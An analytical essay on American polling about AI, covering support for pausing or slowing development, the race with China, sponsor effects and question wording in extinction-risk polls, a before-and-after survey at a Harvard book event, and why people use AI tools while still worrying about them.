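After reading about such systems, most people expect companies to succeed in building them. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 49% thought expert-level AI would exist within two years, and the same share thought superhuman AI would exist within five. Only 23% thought that something would prevent superhuman AI, whether a government or the limits of the technology. A large part of the public therefore expects companies to build such systems fairly soon, but does not want them to do so under current conditions.

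### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

The AI Policy Institute, a US nonprofit that advocates more cautious AI development, was among the first to ask about slowing down. In 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the institute. Vox reports that 72% wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. TIME mentions another early result from the institute, in which respondents were 82% to 8% in favor of slowing down to account for the risk of an accidental catastrophe.

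A year later, Public First found far less support for slowing down. Dupont and colleagues report that, when asked about the pace of advanced AI development given its potential benefits and risks, around a third of Americans wanted to slow it and around a third wanted to keep the current pace. Much of the difference from 2023 is probably because respondents could choose the current pace, and some may be because the question mentioned benefits. National polls in 2026 also offered a middle answer, yet six or seven in ten people called the pace too fast, so opinion has probably become more cautious since 2024.

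The 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll shows how a two-way choice can produce a large majority. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) reports that 77% said businesses should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, while 23% preferred rapid progress despite errors. Baby boomers favoured the slower course most strongly (91%) and millennials least (63%). But hardly anyone wants mistakes, and the poll had no suitable answer for people who think companies can move at today's speed without making many.

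In September 2026, several pollsters asked whether to pause or stop AI development, soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news organisation Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% were unsure. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue. Among people on the left, the figures were 58% and 28%.

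The Blaze describes the 31% as wanting development to continue "unabated", which makes them sound more reckless than the option they chose does. A Ukrainian news report, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), gives the options more fully. One was that AI is already good enough and developers should pause work on more powerful systems to reduce risks. The other was that they should continue because more powerful models would bring significant benefits. Both options included a reason, which makes the question fairer than most. But someone who wants a pause because of the risks, and thinks today's AI is far from good enough, would have had to accept a premise they disagree with.

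Days later, YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common view was that development should slow down. In a national Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, respondents were given four options for what US companies should do. Of these respondents, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down.

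Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The proposal would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligence outright. More than two-thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

| Poll | What respondents could choose | Support for stopping or pausing |
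|---|---|---|
| Common Dreams, on Data for Progress, September 2026 | Whether they agree with a pause and a superintelligence ban | More than two-thirds |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Whether they support an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| The Blaze, on Politico, September 2026 | A pause, or continuing | 48% |
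| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stopping until safety can be evaluated, slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Most of these polls differ in several ways at once, including their samples and the exact policy, but the two rows from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) come from one survey and compare the same ban with two different alternatives. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 about banning systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, voters preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, they preferred the standards by 66% to 21%, so support for the ban was 42 points lower.

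So a majority for a pause can mean little more than that people want someone to restrain the companies. When a poll also offers a milder restraint, most people choose it. Quinnipiac's result fits this, since 77% chose either slowing down or stopping, but fewer than a third chose stopping.

### Competition with China

The most common argument against a pause is that China would overtake the United States. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. Only 12% thought the US was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure.

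People who warn that a pause would throw away America's lead are therefore appealing to a lead that few Americans believe exists. Most Americans still think it is at least somewhat important for the US to lead. In the Pew survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Older people and Republicans were much more likely to call it extremely or very important: 56% of those aged 65 and over did, compared with 26% of those under 30, and 54% of Republicans did, compared with 34% of Democrats.

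In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, competing with China came far behind keeping AI under human control as a priority. The Los Angeles Times reports that slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China highly important. That share is close to Pew's figure for American leadership.

When pollsters make people choose between caution and winning, the result depends heavily on whether the cautious option includes the possibility of losing.

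| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, on the AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A careful, controlled approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | As fast as possible, to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans cautious |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, to manage potential risks | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 cautious, 2 in 10 fast |
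| Dupont and colleagues, May 2024 | Responsible development, even if it means slowing down and letting China take the lead | Rapid development, to stay at the technological frontier | 35% cautious, 43% fast |

Public First's poll was the only one with a warning in the cautious option that China might take the lead, and the only one in which caution lost. A change in opinion is an unlikely explanation, because this poll and the AI Policy Institute's appeared within about two months of each other. The wording of the fast option doesn't explain the difference either, because all three versions included the claim that speed would keep America in front. The warning about China in the cautious option is the most plausible cause, although the polls also used different samples. About 22% of Public First's respondents didn't know, so its result was not a clear victory for speed.

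The careful approach in the institute's question was also described as a way to keep dangerous tools out of the hands of America's enemies, so a person who cared only about beating those enemies might still have picked it. In another question from the same poll of 1,040 Americans, 50% wanted the US to use its advantage in AI to prevent any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. That question was based on the US having an advantage, but only one in eight adults in Pew's 2026 survey thought it had one.

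Many Americans seem to want AI development to slow down and the US to win the race. CBS News reports that most Americans think the US must develop AI faster than China, in the same poll that found a general wish to slow down. These views are compatible if China also slows down, or if people think the US can slow down and still be faster. CBS News didn't establish which of these its respondents had in mind. Trump's voters are similarly divided in the Politico poll, where 44% favour a pause and, Irtafax reports, nearly half think the US must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead involves risk.

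### Whether campaign groups get the answers they pay for

A sponsor can influence a poll without inventing anything, by choosing the order of the questions, building assumptions into them and leaving out some answers. Polls on AI include examples of all three.

Question order is a concern in the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 adults that the Bullfinch Group ran from 6 to 11 September 2025 for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. One question was whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, for instance to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The next question in the published list was whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they considered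 safety rules just after reading about nuclear weapons. A pollster can measure this effect by reversing the order for a random half of the sample.

The Future of Life Institute is harder to fault on this point. Respondents probably rated benefits and risks before answering the policy questions, since the report presents them in that order. But they rated 13 benefits and 12 risks, so the list didn't favour either side.

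The AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey used a question more likely to encourage agreement. In it, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody presents the opposing case. When the Future of Life Institute offered a range of answers on superhuman AI, 64% chose a ban or a delay until it is proven safe. The 18-point gap is consistent with the tendency to agree, though the surveys were eight months apart and covered different populations.

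Still, independent polls mostly agree with the campaign groups' numbers. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that 56% of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and Pew found that 52% of all adults were. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, based on a random sample of 1,001 registered voters, found an even larger majority for careful development over a race with China than the institute's poll did.

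Polls also find majority support for regulating advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support between 59% and 78%. Quinnipiac University, which has no stake in the matter, found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

The sample is a bigger weakness of the institute's 2026 survey than any bias in its questions. Respondents came from opt-in web panels. Among those aged 65 and over, 73% were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. YouGov's opt-in panel shows a similar age pattern, but several random samples show the reverse, so the institute's figures for young voters deserve little trust. The institute does account for weighting in its margin of error, which is 4.2 points for 1,007 people instead of the 3.1 that the simple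 formula would give.

Some polls with a political message come from people who don't want to slow AI down. In the foreword to Public First's 2024 report, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation argues that the US must stay on the frontier of AI and that the media regularly vilify AI companies. The poll still found only 23% in favour of trying to create a superintelligence.

Sponsors influence polls most clearly through what they ask and how they summarise the answers. A group that wants a pause can ask about a pause alone and leave out the option of slowing down. The AI Policy Institute included rival options, and its respondents favoured mandatory standards over a ban. The institute presents those standards as the voters' choice. Its executive director, Daniel Colson, had already told TIME in 2024 that voters don't see stopping AI development as an option and prefer a "third path"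 with guardrails. His surveys support him, but mandatory standards had the advantage of being the compromise option in both comparisons.

### What people would give up for a pause

It is easy to support a pause when the question doesn't mention its drawbacks. The Future of Life Institute's survey didn't ask the 64% who supported a pause how long it should last, whether China would have to join or what they would have to give up. Their answers show that a pause would start with a good deal of public support, but not how much would remain after opponents had spent months talking about China and delayed medical treatments.

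The few questions that mention a downside to slowing AI suggest that support depends on what the downside is. Quinnipiac's respondents overwhelmingly accepted safety standards that would slow AI down, but this was hardly a sacrifice, because most of them wanted it to slow down anyway. In the Politico poll, 48% supported a pause even though it meant giving up significant benefits, and far fewer supported continuing. When caution meant letting China take the lead, respondents in 2024 rejected it by 8 points. Concern has grown in the two years since, so the result might be different now, but only asking the same question again would settle it.

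Delaying AI might also delay cures for diseases, perhaps the most painful sacrifice, but none of these pollsters asked about it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, and a majority wanted such AI delayed or banned, so at least 40% of adults must have held both views. A pollster could ask them whether they would still want the delay if it postponed a cancer treatment by five years.

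People are also less willing to condemn AI in principle than to restrict powerful systems. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that, regardless of its potential benefits, creating AI would be wrong. In Public First's 2024 poll, more people called a ban on new AI research a bad idea (35%) than wanted one immediately (22%), which was true of only two other policies. Both questions covered AI as a whole, including the tools people already use, so people could give these answers and still strongly oppose superintelligence.

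Support for a pause can also be broad without affecting how people vote. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026, just 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The share may have risen since the warnings of September. In the AI Policy Institute's survey a week later, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

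## How wording changes answers about human extinction

Depending on the question, 16% to 73% of Americans seem to worry that AI will wipe out humanity. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens that August to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16% picked "robots / artificial intelligence". Quinnipiac University reported in September 2026 that 73% were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. Worry may well have grown in the 13 months between the two polls, but hardly by 57 points. Someone who is concerned about AI but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all more likely to cause human extinction would count as worried only in the second poll.

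### The same opinions as a minority and a majority

Three polls with more direct questions about the danger show how much the results depend on the answer scale. In a poll for Yahoo in October 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely each of a list of predictions was to "come true at some point in the future", including "AI will destroy humanity". Respondents could choose "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely" or "not likely at all".

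In September 2026, Public First's poll for Politico used a scale of risk instead. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the three highest answers on the scale as "almost certain", "significant" and "moderate". The lower answers were very low risk or no risk, according to Irtafax. In October 2026, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked respondents to rate several possible consequences of AI's growth, including human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the share who called each one a "high risk".

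| Poll | Most alarmed answer | With the next answer added | With a third added |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, for Yahoo, October 2025 | Very likely: 20% | Somewhat likely: 53% | – |
| The Express Tribune, on Politico, September 2026 | Almost certain: 17% | Significant risk: 37% | Moderate risk: 63% |
| The Pulse of NH, on ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk: 33% | – | – |

A journalist could use these polls to report that most Americans fear extinction (53% or 63%) or that most don't (20%, 33% or 37%). The underlying opinions may be nearly the same. Somebody who told ABC's pollster that the risk was high would probably have chosen "significant" or "almost certain" in the Politico poll, and the shares giving those answers are close (33% and 37%). Politico's majority also includes the 26% who chose "moderate", and Yahoo's includes the 34% who chose "somewhat likely". ABC's 33% excludes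 anyone who saw a real but smaller risk, so the other two-thirds aren't necessarily unworried.

The press then simplifies these answers. Android Central (2025) covered the Yahoo poll under a headline saying that most Americans think AI *will* destroy humanity one day, although only one in five had called this very likely. Politico's own summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that 63% say AI *could* do so. This wording is too weak rather than too strong, because people who rate the risk as very low also think it could happen.

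Polls that ask what is "likely" can still get different answers. Jain reports that 27% of registered voters in The Argument's poll of May and June 2026 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, about half the 53% in Yahoo's poll who thought it likely that AI would "destroy humanity". The samples differ, but the wording is a more plausible reason for the gap. Extinction has one meaning, whereas some people may take "destroy humanity" to include ruined livelihoods or a culture full of machine-made junk.

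Other answers in the Yahoo poll support this reading. Just before the predictions, YouGov asked whether AI would have a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on humanity, and 47% said mostly negative. So at least 6% of respondents called it likely that AI would destroy humanity but didn't expect its effect to be mostly negative. Either they didn't take "destroy" literally or they used "somewhat likely" to mean a chance well below 50%.

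The phrase also doesn't specify who would do the destroying. In the Yahoo poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that people could no longer control it. CBS News found in September 2026 that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using AI to harm others. A respondent who fears terrorists using AI to design a virus and one who fears an AI that its makers can't control can both say that AI will destroy humanity, but they would want different precautions.

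### Why the answers move

The best way to measure a wording effect is a split-sample experiment. The pollster randomly gives half the respondents one version of a question and half another, so any difference too large for chance must come from the wording. None of the extinction polls described here did this, but comparing questions within one survey, or between similar surveys, still gives some idea of how wording affects answers.

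**Agreement bias**, which may also have raised the AI Policy Institute's figures, probably affected the Yahoo poll, where majorities called all five predictions about AI likely:

- AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can: 64%.
- AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it: 63%.
- AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence: 61%.
- AI will become so advanced that it helps solve problems like cancer and climate change: 60%.
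- AI will destroy humanity: 53%.

The second and third shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called it likely both that AI will never be smarter than people and that it will be too intellectually advanced for them to control. These predictions are barely compatible, so it seems likely that many respondents found each one reasonable as they came to it. The poll better supports a headline that most Americans think AI will *never* surpass human intelligence than the one about destruction.

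To measure the bias, YouGov could have given half the sample the reverse prediction, that humanity will survive AI. Suppose 65% of that half had called survival likely, while 53% of the other half called destruction likely. The two shares would total 118%, and the extra 18 points would show how many people answer "likely" to whichever outcome they are asked about.

**Lists of risks** may make people worry about a danger they would never have brought up themselves, but they may also make extinction look remote by placing it beside more familiar troubles. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing and 54% of greater economic inequality, all well above the 33% for extinction. YouGov found a similar pattern in a 2026 survey about technology in general, with 84% concerned about misinformation and 41% about a technology ending the human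 race. To find out which effect is stronger, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample about extinction alone.

The results change again when respondents have to choose from the list. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, AI came fifth among the most likely causes of extinction, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). The party pattern also differed. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans, but only 12% of Democrats picked AI from YouGov's list, compared with 18% of Republicans. The gap in YouGov's poll is small enough to be chance, but Democrats were clearly not more likely to pick AI, probably because 56% of them used one of their three picks on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

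The same list also gives a rough idea of how many answers to ignore. 3% of respondents included a zombie apocalypse among their choices, and 2% included an alien invasion. Some of them were presumably joking or clicking at random, which matters much more when a poll reports 5% than when it reports 53%.

**A missing "don't know" option** matters here as it did in the polls on AI's pace. When YouGov, polling for Yahoo, asked about AI's effect on humanity, 13% said they were not sure. The next question, about a prediction that AI will destroy humanity, had no such option. If most of those undecided people chose "somewhat likely", they pushed the share who called the prediction likely above half.

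Nobody can correct for this after the fact, because undecided people don't always lean the same way. Two polls in the autumn of 2026 asked about AI and society:

| Poll | Negative | Positive | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 57% | 42% | 1% |

The first row is from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the second poll, almost everyone gave a positive or negative answer, and the positive share was 31 points higher than in the first, while the negative share was 18 points higher. Undecided people seem to have leaned towards the hopeful answer, although the questions differed, since Reuters asked about the impact AI is having now.

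When pollsters asked whether the country was heading in the right direction, the option to be unsure apparently drew almost entirely people who would otherwise have given the negative answer. In October 2025, AP-NORC (2025) found 30% saying "right" and 69% "wrong", with almost nobody undecided. In YouGov's poll for Yahoo two weeks later, 31% said the country was headed in the right direction, 59% said it was on the wrong track and 10% were not sure.

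Ordinary words describe small probabilities poorly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, The Straits Times reports. If he thinks it is 15%, he could honestly tell YouGov that this is "not very likely", which would put him among the 47% in the Yahoo poll who called destruction unlikely. He could also honestly tell Public First that the risk is "significant", which would put him among the 63% in the Politico poll who supposedly fear it. "Likely" refers only to probability, but people judge a "risk" partly by how bad the result would be. Part of the gap between the polls could therefore exist even if every respondent answered carefully and consistently.

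Asking for a percentage removes this ambiguity, but people may say "fifty-fifty" when they mean only that they don't know. In the results, that answer looks the same as a belief that the chance of human extinction is 50%.

**Opinions formed on the spot** make all of these effects larger, because people who have never considered a question build an answer from whatever comes to mind, including the question's wording and recent news. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 40% said they understood the issues surrounding AI "not very much" or "not at all". Public First's poll for Politico, for example, came soon after the warnings from Coxon and Amodei. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

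Jain's figures suggest that many people who call human extinction likely don't firmly expect it. Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, nearly all (25% of the whole sample) did not include AI among their two most important issues. Some may think that politicians can't prevent extinction, or that it is centuries away, but those beliefs probably don't explain the answers of a quarter of voters.

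### What a controlled test can show

The Yahoo poll contains one split-sample experiment, on the demolition of the East Wing of the White House to make room for a ballroom. Both halves of the sample read the same description, and one half also read President Trump's statement that the wing would be "more beautiful than ever". Approval was 26% in both halves, and disapproval was 57% without the statement and 59% with it.

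Each half had about 885 people, and the margin of error for the difference between them is about 6 points. Trump's words could have moved opinion by a few points in either direction, but a large effect is very unlikely, so wording does not always matter much. Most Americans already had a firm view of Trump (only 4% were unsure whether they approved of him), and one more sentence from him added little information. Wording probably matters more for questions about human extinction, because far fewer people have a settled view of it, but this is an inference from weaker evidence.

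A pollster could settle the matter cheaply by giving half the sample a scale with "moderate risk" and the other half a scale without it. Ipsos (2026) put some questions to only half the sample in its April 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post. Each half had nearly 1,300 adults and a margin of error of 2.8 points. The difference between two such halves has a margin of about 4 points (2.8 × √2), so a change of 20 points would be unmistakable.

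Some pollsters already vary the order of the answers. AP-NORC reverses it for half the sample when it asks about the country's direction. When Pew Research Center asks about excitement and concern over AI, it rotates the first two answers and always keeps "equally concerned and excited" last. Rotation stops either side from gaining by coming first, but it can't show how many of the 37% who chose the middle answer would have called themselves concerned if that answer hadn't been offered.

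### Changing minds at a book event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) kept the wording fixed and varied what people had just heard. On 11 March 2026, Harvard hosted an evening about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

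About 180 people attended the event. Before and after it, Kestin and Soares asked them to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming outsiders did little to hinder the companies. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The main analysis covers the 89 people whom the researchers could match across both surveys. About half of them worked outside academia, and only four were undergraduates.

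The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper summarises as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change look bigger than it was, because the ranges are so wide that the median can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle move to the next range. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

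Those who knew least about the arguments beforehand moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject.) The decline among self-described experts comes from two people, so it isn't evidence that expertise makes people sceptical. The pattern in the other groups is what we would expect if newcomers held their views loosely. Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 points for everyone. An hour of argument, mostly from one side, made many of them both more worried and more certain.

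Overall, 29 of the 35 changed answers moved up. The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, meaning that this result is 3,734 times as probable if changed answers tend to move up at the observed rate as it is if they are equally likely to move either way. The ratio is strong evidence against the second explanation, but it doesn't show why people moved up.

There was no control group, so the shift in answers could have several causes. The arguments may have persuaded people. But some may have felt pressure to give the answer the evening had been leading up to, a problem that Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Others may have thought harder the second time. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if sceptics were more likely to skip the second, the shift looks larger than it was. The researchers also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, and the long discussion could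 have changed how much people thought they had known before. If an event had more applicants than seats, organisers could create a control group by admitting people by lottery and also surveying those they turned away.

Self-selection also limits how far these answers apply to other people, since who answers can affect the results as much as a question's wording. Before Soares spoke, the median attendee already put the risk at around 50%, while AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar 2023 question that didn't ask them to assume companies would be unhindered. Before the event, 93% of attendees also agreed with a well-known statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In earlier surveys using the same statement, 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

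### Open and closed questions

All the extinction polls above used closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers. An open question, such as "What worries you most about AI?", lets people reply in their own words. Because the question doesn't mention extinction, the number of people who bring it up is better evidence of how many already think about it. Asking which political issues matter most provides similar evidence, even when the pollster supplies the choices, because people have to weigh AI against issues like prices and healthcare.

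Open-ended questions have drawbacks too. People tend to mention whatever was in the news that week, and a person who writes "jobs" may be just as worried about extinction but have stopped at one answer. Someone also has to sort thousands of replies into categories and decide, for instance, whether "it'll take over" refers to extinction, unemployment or general unease.

A campaign manager who wants to know whether AI will win votes should therefore ask an open question, or ask people to weigh AI against other issues. A researcher who wants to know how likely people think extinction is, or whether that estimate is rising, needs a closed question with a literal description of the event, a time limit, numerical answers that distinguish 1% from 10%, and a "don't know" option. A survey can include both types of question, as long as the open one comes first.

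## Why people use AI tools and still worry about AI

Most American adults use AI and most think it is developing too fast, so many must do both. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in June and July 2026 that 79% had used or interacted with AI in the past month. The Los Angeles Times reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast in September's AP-NORC poll. If the two random samples are comparable, at least 43% of adults (79 + 64 − 100) are in both groups.

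Using AI tools is consistent with worrying about AI. People who use AI heavily expect more benefits from it than other people do, but they expect just as much harm to jobs and privacy, and no individual can prevent that harm by giving up chatbots.

### How many people use AI

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University researchers, surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026. According to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. The sample came from an online opt-in source, which could overstate AI use, although the researchers weighted it by internet use, among other factors.

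Other pollsters get different figures because they define use differently. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. Annenberg's 79% is higher than the Rutgers figure even though it covers only one month. Its question included "interacting" with AI, and some people probably counted the AI summaries that search engines show above their results.

The share of people who have ever tried AI can hardly fall, so it is a poor measure of whether people are using AI more. In Annenberg's panel, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in June and July, and the share not using it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Both changes are a little larger than chance would usually produce, though summer holidays may account for some of the decline in use.

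In the Yahoo poll of October 2025, 85% of people who had used a chatbot called it at least somewhat helpful, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* on the blog SmarterArticles (2026). A majority in the same poll thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity.

### Are the users and the worriers different people?

In Annenberg's survey, people who use AI more are less likely to expect it to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. The share who expect this is 54% among people who had not used AI in the past month, 40% among light users, who had used it up to a few times, and 29% among heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day.

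But non-users are only about a fifth of adults, so they can't be most of the people who expect a negative impact. Multiplying each group's size by its share of pessimists shows that about seven in ten pessimists had used AI in the past month. These pessimistic users make up 28% of all adults.

The answers on particular subjects show where heavy users differ from non-users:

| Expected impact over ten years | Non-users: positive / negative | Heavy users: positive / negative |
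|---|---|---|
| The US as a whole | 9% / 54% | 29% / 29% |
| Medical research (spring) | 31% / 27% | 72% / 10% |
| Education and skills | 14% / 49% | 44% / 31% |
| Mental health (spring) | 9% / 47% | 23% / 45% |
| Employment and jobs | 7% / 58% | 16% / 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 6% / 68% | 7% / 69% |

Heavy users are as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm jobs, privacy and mental health. They are more hopeful about the country mainly because they expect AI to do more good in medicine and education. Most heavy users (63%) say the government has done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users. The margin of error for a difference between these groups is about 10 points, so there could be a modest gap on jobs or privacy, but it would be much smaller than the 25-point gap on the country as a whole.

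The Rutgers survey found even less difference in worry, with half of all adults and 48% of daily users saying they were worried about AI. Daily users were much more likely to say they understood the basics of how AI works (82%, compared with 59% of all adults). But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users averaged 49% correct and the whole sample 48%. So heavy users' milder view of AI's overall effect is not obviously better informed.

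A survey that compares AI users with non-users can't show whether using AI makes people more hopeful about it or hopeful people are more willing to use it.

### Private benefits and shared harms

A person who uses a chatbot to draft a letter gets all of the benefit, while lost jobs or widespread misinformation would also affect people who never used it. The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 asked 2,545 adults from a random panel whether AI was good or bad for them and for society. The Pulse of NH reports that 50% called it good for them and 49% bad, while 42% called it good for society and 57% bad.

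The gap is in the expected direction, but it is only 8 points. These totals imply at least 7% of adults think AI is good for them and bad for society. The true share could be much higher, but most people could also have given the same answer to both questions.

Half of adults don't think AI's benefits to them outweigh its harms. If this poll and Annenberg's are comparable, at least 28% of adults used AI in a given month even though they call it bad for them (79 + 49 − 100). Some of them may find the tools useful but fear for their jobs.

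People are also less likely to expect major benefits from AI than major harms. In the ABC poll, 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, 20% saw a big chance of it making people more productive, and 13% saw a big chance of it creating many new jobs. Nearly two-thirds saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. Someone can find AI tools convenient and still think the convenience doesn't make up for people losing their jobs.

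### Use that people did not choose

Some people use AI because they have to. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work, up from 32% in late 2024, and 31% said their job required it. If everyone whose job requires AI actually uses it, about seven in ten people who use AI at work have some obligation to.

But employers' demands can't explain why so many people use AI at all. Rutgers also found that 68% of adults used it for personal purposes, only 4 points below the share who had ever used a major AI tool, so hardly anyone seems to use AI only for work. Employers' demands may explain more about how often people use it, but the published figures don't include frequency of use.

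People can also feel pressure to use AI because their competitors use it. In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29 for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, 52% of school students thought they would need to know how to use AI in later education, and 48% thought they would need to for their careers. A student who dislikes AI still has a reason to learn it if other applicants for the same job will know how to use it.

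The use of AI built into other products is the hardest to measure. Annenberg's broad question probably counted some of it, but none of these surveys separates people who chose to open a chatbot from people who got an AI answer without asking for one.

### Today's tools and tomorrow's systems

Perhaps people like the AI they have and fear what comes next. Mills (2026) reports a small example in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, ran focus groups in which participants heard that data centres support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix. Some replied that those services already worked well and asked why more data centres were needed. People who reason this way about AI can use today's chatbots every day and still think development is too fast.

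However, people also see harm in present AI and benefits in future AI. In Reuters' September poll, far more people called AI's current impact negative than positive. And 72% of heavy users expect AI to be good for medical research over the next ten years.

What AI is used for seems to matter at least as much. Rutgers asked about AI in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision in any of these. More would let it assist a person, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. Between 45% and 54% would keep AI out of such decisions. These are uses of present-day software, so people don't object only to superintelligence. Many people who are happy to use AI themselves don't want an employer or a parole board to use it in decisions about them.

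Trust may depend on politics too. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans in the Rutgers surveys had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while the national figure had barely changed. Donald Trump's return to the presidency is a likelier cause than how well people's chatbots worked, though the survey can't establish that. We would expect chatbot performance to move both parties in the same direction. Support for strict regulation remained similar in both parties, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans.

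### Young people who use AI and like it less

Regular use of AI has not made young people more positive about it. In Gallup's survey, 51% of those aged 14 to 29 used generative AI at least weekly, almost the same share as in 2025, but their feelings about it worsened. The table shows the share who agreed that AI made them feel each emotion. The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

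| Feeling | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Never use AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | – | 49% | 69% | 28% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| Anxious | about the same | 42% | 28% | 60% |
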